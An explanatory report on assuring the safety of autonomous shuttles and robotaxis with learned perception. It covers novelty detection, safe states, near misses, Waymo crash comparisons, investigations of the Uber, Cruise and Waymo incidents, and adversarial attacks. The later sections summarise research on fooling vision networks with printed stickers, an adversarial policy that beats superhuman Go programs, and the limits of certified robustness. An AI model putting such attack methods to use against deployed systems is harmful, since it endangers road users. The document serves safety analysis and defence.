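The features a network learns can fail to separate new kinds of input from familiar ones. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a network learned to recognise six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The researchers then showed it pictures from the other four classes. Most of these stayed near the centre of the feature space instead of lying far from everything familiar. Training had pulled the familiar classes outwards, and some of the new pictures landed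 among them. The network had learned only the features it needed to tell its six classes apart, so it could not represent what made the new pictures different.

Large models trained on very varied images have richer features, and Dietterich credits them with major improvements. A model trained on many kinds of vehicle is more likely to distinguish a one-wheeled electric board from them. He considers the methods mature but says none can guarantee to detect everything new, which agrees with the theoretical results of Fang and colleagues.

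Benchmark scores can also drop sharply on new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to flag statements on which two language models were both wrong. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on and between 0.64 and 0.66 on others. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen mistake above a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Spotting unfamiliar scenes is a different task, but the shuttle's makers could see a similar drop, because they would also have to develop their detector on known examples and rely on it for unknown ones.

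Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms if new scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is new, and the detector flags every new scene but also 1 percent of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it would raise 100 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. A shuttle that meets one scene a minute for twelve hours a day would have about seven false alarms a day and one real alarm every two weeks.

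To make half the alarms real, the makers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. They could do that by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more new scenes. The proportion of real alarms also depends on how common new scenes are. If one scene in 200 is new, as in the shuttle log used earlier to estimate unseen types, about a third of the same detector's alarms would be real.

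How much false alarms matter depends on how the shuttle responds. If it only slows down for a few seconds, seven false alarms a day may be acceptable. If it stops and calls an operator, the operator will soon expect alarms to be false and may dismiss a real one.

### Where is it safe to stop?

A guard needs a safe state, a condition the machine can enter when something goes wrong. For a train, this is usually a standstill. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so there was no need to determine which program was right.

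The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long. This was acceptable because the crew could still fly and land safely with backup procedures. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a function it cannot do without has to keep working after a failure. For such functions, designers use three or more programs and a vote on their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee count a failure of such a function even if it is detected, because detection does not help when there is nothing safe to switch to.

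Road vehicles are in between. The shuttle can stop almost anywhere, but it may then block an ambulance or be standing on a tram line. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services. If a fleet of twenty shuttles stopped for every false alarm in the example above, it would make about 140 unnecessary stops a day. Each shuttle could instead pull over at a suitable place, but until then it would have to keep driving with the perception system that had just raised the alarm.

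The hazard analysis therefore also has to cover the safe state. A shuttle that stops whenever its confidence is low may hit fewer people but still cause a death by delaying an ambulance. A count of its collisions would not include that death.

### Near misses and redesign

Guards cannot prevent every failure, so Dietterich proposes using near misses to find new kinds of failure before they hurt anyone. Designers set safety margins around known hazards, such as a minimum distance between a vehicle and pedestrians, and record every time the vehicle enters a margin. Hard braking and sudden steering also count as warning signs.

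Some near misses occur even though the required safety margin is kept. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and it does so only because a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's log would record no violation, but the car would have hit the pedestrian if they had not moved. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss and suggests using a causal model of the scene to calculate what would have happened if the person had not reacted. Such a model has to predict how people normally move, and it cannot help if the car never detected the person.

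Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar practice, in which a safety case includes smaller claims that engineers can check during operation, such as that the shuttle stays at least a metre away from people. A single shuttle that often breaks this rule may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet often breaks it, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. Near misses also provide evidence much sooner than collisions. If each shuttle comes too close to someone once in 100 hours, a fleet of twenty running twelve hours a day will record about 17 such events a week, so engineers could tell within a few weeks if a software update had doubled the rate. But nobody knows in advance how many near misses correspond to one collision, and an update could make near misses less common while making some rare kind of collision more likely.

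The obstacle brake can provide some of this evidence. Whenever it stops for something missing from the detector's map, the operator can check the video. If it stopped for a person behind an umbrella, the makers have found a fault in the detector without anyone being hurt, and they have a new training example. If both the detector and the brake miss a person, the miss will go unrecorded unless there is a collision or someone reports it.

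Dietterich argues that the discovery of a new hazard should restart the design process. He says engineers tend to optimise a machine for known hazards, which can leave it fragile against others. They should therefore keep their design tools, models and earlier decisions available so that they can revisit an early choice if necessary. A repair may require only retraining, or it may require a new sensor or a different route. He suggests that AI could help diagnose the cause and safely make some repairs itself, such as marking a newly discovered danger area for the route planner.

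A statistical model by Bishop, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives some theoretical support for repairing machines while they remain in service. In the model, finding and fixing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. The scenario comes from aviation. For the shuttle, each redesign would also make some of the old test evidence out of date. The separate obstacle brake also reduces this problem, because the makers can retrain the detector without changing the brake, and much of the evidence for the brake will still apply.

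## Records of deployed vehicles and accident investigations

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest operating record for a safety-critical machine with learned perception. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences.

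| Kind of crash | Waymo's cars | Average human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who caused them. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

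The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators of automated cars filed from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736 crashes to the police, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. The judgements are subjective, but the method doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

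The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Adjusted for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, the IIHS figures for human drivers are 1.96 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco, the adjusted IIHS figure is 1.87, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but it greatly affects the comparison. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90 percent below Waymo's benchmark and 64 percent below the adjusted IIHS figure.

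Teoh and colleagues also point out that about half of the Waymos in their sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could have been hurt. The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Beating that average benefits the public, but the researchers add that it does not make a driverless car "safe".

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might bear some responsibility. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long. These findings rest on reports that Waymo wrote, though they agree with the IIHS finding that driverless Waymos rarely ran into the car in front.

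In one of the 78 crashes, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not approved for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. A little over two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out such crashes because nothing touched its car, and police data would not include an untouched car either.

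### Deaths

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the American average.

People have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right. According to Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle then ran over the rider and drove away. In August 2026, after the period Waymo analyzed, a man in Dallas died when an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026).

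Federal crash reports record how severe a crash was but not who was at fault. The entry for the Tempe crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists a fatality and records that the car was within its operational design domain. In all three crashes, the first impact came from a vehicle with a human driver or rider. Excluding the crashes for that reason would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, because the statistics for human drivers also include drivers who were hit by someone else.

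With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the fatal crash rate rises to about 2.3 per 100 million miles. The fairest human comparison comes from the IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national average partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At this rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than the average driver would be in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence that Waymo prevents deaths is encouraging but not yet conclusive. Waymo also says that it has driven too few miles to judge.

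### What the record can predict

Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of five cities, averaged over every version of the software. How well this record predicts future crashes depends on how much the cars and their operating areas change.

Waymo combines the data from all its software releases because splitting it would leave too little for each. Its total was 170 million miles in December 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it drove about 17 million miles a month. A release that served the whole fleet for one month without a serious crash would support an upper limit of 3/17, or about 0.18, serious crashes per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21. That record would therefore show only that the release is probably no worse than a human driver, and would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

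Miles driven before an update are still evidence about the current cars if updates rarely make the cars worse. Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at the end of 2025 and still 82 percent six months and 100 million miles later, so the reduction was about the same over the newest miles as over the earlier ones. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that use evidence from before an update, but applying them requires grounds for believing that the update was an improvement. A stable crash rate supports that belief for ordinary crashes, but much less for rare ones, which might not show up for several releases.

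Expansion to new cities also makes the past record a weaker guide to future safety. The IIHS analysis found that Waymo had 3 percent more crashes per mile than human drivers in Austin in 2024, though on very few miles. Waymo now reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 cities by November 2026. The comparison with human drivers covers five of them, none of which gets much snow.

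### The Uber death in Tempe

An accident investigation can reconstruct how a failure developed. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was under software control, with a safety driver on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to establish how the software had classified Herzberg.

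| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

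Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to identify that she was walking steadily across the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced because of false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact.

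The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 43 miles an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 27 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The software had already been tracking something in the road for four seconds when the car reached the last point at which it could have stopped before hitting her.

A person crossing a road at night is not a rare event, but it was unforeseen in the sense used here because Uber's designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The changing labels suggest that a person pushing a bicycle may also have been unfamiliar to the classifier. An ordinary hazard analysis could have found the missing provision, since analysts would ask what happens when a pedestrian is somewhere unexpected.

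A simple safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency brake, would probably have saved the pedestrian, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with the brake working. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

### The woman under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

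This event was rare and, it seems, unforeseen. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles. The chance of such a collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 percent, so road testing could easily have missed it.

Systematic hazard analysis had a better chance of anticipating the danger. Analysts using STPA, Leveson's method, identify when each command would be dangerous, and "pull over" is clearly dangerous when somebody is under the car. They could have recognized this without imagining how the person got there. They would still have needed a way for the car to detect the person, which is harder than identifying the hazard.

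The death in Dallas in August 2026 also began when a human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian towards a driverless car. An accident that looks like a freak event to one company will probably happen again once fleets drive hundreds of millions of miles.

Staying put after a collision can also be wrong. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked but ran over his foot, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. This is a guess, but if it is right, a fix for one accident may have contributed to another.

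Stopping can also fail as a safe state when many cars stop at once. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet-wide stop is rare, but engineers know to look for common-cause failures. They could have asked what all the cars depended on and what would happen if it failed.

### Road works and school buses

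The incidents that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways were less unusual. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

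Construction closures are common, and Waymo already knew about the problem. In June it had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The November order followed "recurring incursions" despite corrective action. Closures differ in their cones, signs and layout, so some may still have been out of distribution for the software.

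The patrol car case resembles the earlier example of the crossing attendant. The software may have detected every car correctly but lacked a rule against passing them. Traffic breaks are rare on any one journey, but police use them routinely, and designers could have listed them.

Ordinary statistics could have shown whether the June repair worked. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 closures without an incursion would support an upper bound of one incursion per 1,000 closures. A large fleet could collect that evidence with safety drivers on board before returning to driverless operation.

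School buses stop for children every school day, and American law requires other drivers to stop when a bus shows its flashing red lights and stop arm. Waymo vehicles drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025 and issued a recall in December. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the software was installed.

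This does not prove that the update had no effect, because Waymo probably drove more miles in the year after it than in all the years before, and schools had started looking for violations. But the update did not fix the whole problem. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker for help. The NTSB found that the worker wrongly indicated that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove past. Retraining the car's perception would not have prevented the worker's mistake.

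### What investigations reveal and miss

Crash rates leave out most of these events because nobody was hurt. They also miss the harm a driverless car causes by obstructing others. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes an empty Waymo that blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion until a deputy constable drove it away. Investigations and incident reports can reveal such hazards long before there are enough injuries to change a crash rate.

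Accident investigations can also find causes outside the learned component. The investigation of the Uber crash found that the safety driver was distracted, automatic emergency braking was disabled, and the company had assessed its risks poorly. A better pedestrian detector would have helped, but several cheaper changes would have helped too.

Investigators mostly learn about failures that someone sees. A death attracts attention, and a bystander may film a robotaxi that tries to pass the police. But investigators may never learn that a car failed to detect a pedestrian if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb in time. The number of investigations involving school buses therefore does not show what share of the total risk involves them. Hindsight also makes accidents look easier to prevent than they were. An analysis that listed the danger of pulling over with a person under the car would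 have listed hundreds of other dangers, and engineers would have had to choose which to work on.

The evidence also depends on what companies disclose. Cruise did not fully report the dragging to NHTSA, which later imposed a consent order. Understanding AI found that Tesla removes the description of events from its crash reports. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates without similar figures from them. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

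### Does repair in service make a fleet safer?

Aviation has the most developed system for repairing a fleet in service. When an aviation authority finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict the aircraft. Operators may not fly an aircraft that does not comply.

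In 2015, laboratory testing showed that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power if its generator control units had been running continuously for 248 days. A software counter in each unit would then overflow. (A counter that can hold 2³¹ hundredths of a second fills up after 248.6 days.) If the units had all been switched on together, they would all fail together, so the spares would not help. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again regularly until Boeing could correct the software. This removed the danger from the whole fleet before anyone was hurt.

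The directive for the 737 MAX was less successful. Investigators identified the hazard after the first crash, in October 2018, and the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. But it left the faulty design in service, so safety depended on pilots recognising the failure and responding in time. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came in March 2019, before Boeing had finished the new software.

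Commercial flying has become much safer during the decades in which authorities have issued such directives. Engines, navigation and training also improved in that time, so it is hard to say how much the directives contributed.

The data on driverless cars are consistent with Bishop's model, in which repairing faults in service helps in the long run, but they are not strong evidence for it. In the IIHS analysis, Waymo's injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, but the whole study included only 14 such crashes. Since then, Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers has been steady. Waymo may be repairing old faults about as fast as growth exposes new ones, or the repairs may concern failures too rare to affect the average.

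Robotaxi companies can distribute a repair much faster than airlines can. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because both had the same design fault. Waymo could correct every car with a software update, although an update can also introduce a new fault into every car.

Aviation and car regulators also check repairs differently. An airworthiness directive usually requires a specific action that the authority has already reviewed. In an American car recall, the manufacturer chooses the remedy, and NHTSA may later investigate whether it worked. In Waymo's school bus case, that investigation began almost a year after the company had installed the update.

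Bloomfield and Rushby think learning from failures is appropriate for new technology when some failures are acceptable, but that it can't be applied directly to systems that are too important to fail, where a first accident might do irreversible harm. For those systems, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses and give early warning, so that people can impose controls before an accident.

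## Why a low failure rate does not limit an attacker

The failure rates in the earlier sections all describe accidents. They leave open how often the shuttle would fail if somebody wanted it to.

Let p(x) be the probability that an encounter in normal use takes the form x, and let F(x) be 1 if the shuttle fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Its failure probability per encounter is

Σ p(x) F(x)

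The argument that this number does not limit an attacker runs as follows.

1. The failure probability weights each failing situation by how often it occurs in normal use.
2. An attacker chooses the situation, so those weights no longer apply.
3. A small total can mean that failing situations are rare in normal use, not that there are none.
4. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on whether a failing situation exists, whether they can find it, and whether they can create it in front of the vehicle.

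Suppose the shuttle stops for everyone except people standing beside a certain printed pattern, and in normal use somebody beside such a pattern steps in front of it once in a billion hours. The shuttle then meets the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an attacker discovers the pattern and puts it on a poster at a crossing where ten people an hour step in front of the shuttle, it will fail ten times an hour, which is ten billion times the rate in normal use, with no change to the software.

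The attacker may fail because no such pattern exists, because a search misses it, or because rain or viewing angle stops it from working. But a long run without accidents is weak evidence for any of these, because the test hours would almost never have included such a pattern.

Some claims about accidents also apply to attacks. If the shuttle has no faults, an attacker has no failing situation to find. A justified probability c that the shuttle is fault-free is therefore also a lower limit on its chance of resisting an attack, for the inputs that the claim covers. Learned components seemed to need the weaker claim that their failure rate is very low, which provides no such limit.

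### Several channels, many vehicles

Redundancy protects against accidents because redundant components seldom fail in the same situation. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of situations were hard, two programs failed together about once in a million situations. An attacker who always creates a hard situation, in which each program fails 1 percent of the time, raises the joint failure rate to 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. If the attacker finds a situation that defeats both programs every time, the second program adds no protection.

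Bloomfield and Rushby relate layered defences to the "Swiss cheese model", in which an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. An attacker can look for a line through the holes. Using different kinds of sensor makes this harder, since a printed pattern that fools a camera has no obvious effect on a range sensor. But the attacker can also interfere with all the sensors at once, attacking each one separately. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites published attacks on cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

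Diversity still helps against attackers because it forces them to do more work. Avižienis and colleagues list it among the ways to tolerate intrusions and malicious software. But multiplying two accidental failure rates does not give the size of the benefit.

The same reasoning applies across a fleet. If twenty shuttles each fail independently with probability 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. But they all run the same network, so a pattern that works on one should work on all of them, and an attacker with enough posters could make several fail in one morning. The two Waymo robotaxis that hit the same towed truck were an accidental version of this. Emergency services that had planned for one collision at a time would be unprepared. (The makers could also repair every shuttle with one update, once they understood the attack.)

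### With or without an attacker

*Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, separates safety from security by whether an attacker is present. It classes wrong answers and poor model performance as safety problems. Cybersecurity, as the document defines it, protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against someone acting with malicious intent. That person may have partial or full access to the system, may know how the model works, and may be able to alter some of its training data.

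Safety and security overlap. One of ANSSI's examples is an AI assistant that accidentally writes insecure code, which an attacker later exploits. The shuttle's blind spot for umbrellas is a safety problem when it rains, but it becomes a security problem when somebody uses an umbrella to hide from the detector. Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a French industry white paper, covers only intentional threats and excludes design errors. A company that divides the work this way needs to tell its security team about every gap that its safety team has accepted as rare.

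Avižienis and colleagues describe an attack as two faults acting together. A malicious fault from outside the system exploits a vulnerability inside it, often an innocent design mistake. Here, the umbrella gap is the vulnerability and the attacker's choice of umbrella is the malicious fault. Their taxonomy also includes malicious faults planted during development.

But they give no failure rate for malicious faults. They wrote in 2004 that many considered it unfeasible to evaluate security against intentional faults or safety against accidental design faults, because no widely accepted probability theory existed for either. Conservative Bayesian inference has since supplied some of the missing theory for accidental faults, but it assumes that future operation resembles the past, and an attacker has an incentive to break that assumption.

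### Altered road signs on real cars

Researchers have often fooled image networks in the laboratory, but an attack on a car also has to work on the street. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently deceived one commercial car. Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks work more generally. They used printed stickers to try to keep four recent car models from detecting stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs. The models came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

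Car makers keep their networks secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two publicly available networks, using three previously published methods. They tested 30 combinations of method, network, car and type of sign, driving towards each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour in a sunny rooftop car park.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original publications. Laboratory results also predicted poorly which attack would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, while a method with a published rate of 18.9 percent produced one of the two successes.

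These results are reassuring about ready-made attacks, but three failures in a row are weak evidence. An attack with a 63 percent chance of success would fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. A determined attacker would also redesign the stickers for each car after a failure, which the researchers did not do.

Part of the explanation seems to be that many cars remember signs, which makes real signs harder to hide but false ones easier to plant. The researchers showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. If an attack works half the time at each of five independent moments, it will hide a real sign 3 percent of the time but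 make a false one register 97 percent of the time.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go shows how far average and worst-case performance can differ. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. It exploits KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a ring. The same attack sometimes beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can copy it.

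Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table gives the results when the defended program searched very deeply before each move.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions typical of the attack | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
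| A different type of neural network | 78% |

With less search, new attackers beat the first two programs in about 90 percent of games. The attacker that did this after the nine rounds had used about a quarter as much computing as the defender. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to handle.

The defences did work against attacks that stayed the same. The program that practised from typical positions never lost to the original attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why it matters who commits to a method first. If the attacker does, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender does, the attacker can look for whatever the training missed. A shuttle company commits first when it releases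 its software, and it stays in that position until the next update.

Attacking a Go program is easier than attacking the shuttle in some ways and harder in others. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program and could query its network directly. Somebody attacking the shuttle without a copy would have few attempts, and people might notice them. But a Go player can only place stones where the rules allow, while an attacker can put almost any object in a street. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

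### What noise can reveal about attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that accidental errors and errors caused by an attacker are closely related. If they are right, a measured failure rate gives some information about attacks.

They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

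d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The distance d is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small photograph with 3,072 pixel values lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Random noise spreads its changes across every direction, while an attacker can put the whole change in the direction of the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that the distances for real image networks were close to those given by this formula.

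Error rates under noise are therefore useful evidence, but a low rate provides little protection against an attacker. By the formula, reducing the error rate by a factor of ten million, from 1 percent to one in a billion, would move the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60, making the attacker's smallest successful change less than three times as large.

The link is also weaker for other kinds of disturbance. Training a network on attacks made it better at handling noise, but it was only 55 percent accurate on images with severely altered contrast, while an ordinary network was about 86 percent accurate. Such a network might be a poor choice for a shuttle that has to drive in fog, which reduces contrast.

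In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that ordinary errors on an artificial image task mostly involved cases that people also found difficult, whereas adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Engineers who studied only the ordinary errors would misjudge what an attacker could do. But when the researchers restricted the attacker to images that the task could naturally produce, adversarial errors fell by 90 percent. That may be one reason why attacks are harder in the physical world than on a computer.

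### Certified robustness

Randomised smoothing turns the link with noise into a guarantee. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it, the method replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote. A computer makes many noisy copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the distance within which no change to the image can alter the vote:

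r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, r is about 1.16. The guarantee covers every change within that distance, including the worst one an attacker could choose, so the argument about chosen inputs does not apply to those changes.

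The estimates come from random samples, so some certificates are wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual error rate below 0.1 percent and describes even that as too high for security-critical uses. An attacker cannot raise this rate by choosing the image, because the defender draws the noise afterwards. However, the attacker can keep trying. At 0.1 percent per attempt, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one wrong certificate.

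Smoothing also requires running the network thousands or tens of thousands of times per image. At 10,000 runs per image and ten images a second, the shuttle's computer would have to run its network 100,000 times a second. LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, and extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead replaces much of the sampling with calculation. The method makes certification nearly ten times faster and certifies more images correctly than standard smoothing.

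The same study compares earlier methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this time measuring distance as the plain sum of all changes to the pixel values. The best of the earlier methods it lists gave these results:

| Permitted change | Images with a correct, certified answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% |

Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 3, 1 for each of its three colour values. With this method, fewer than a third of the images had a guarantee against an attacker who could do that. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels could change the image by up to 1,200.

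The distance is also a poor measure of what matters to people. Dimming every pixel value in one of these photographs by 0.01 gives a total change of about 31, ten times the largest distance in the table, but hardly anyone would notice. Opening an umbrella in front of someone changes the pixels far more, yet the correct answer is still "person". A certificate for small pixel changes therefore covers only a small part of what an attacker could do in the street.

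### Can attacks have a rate?

Burglary is deliberate, yet insurers estimate how often it happens. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security in a similar way. They replaced operating time with the attacker's effort, which can include money, skill and time spent studying a copy of the system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

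R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. To estimate breaches per year, one also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year.

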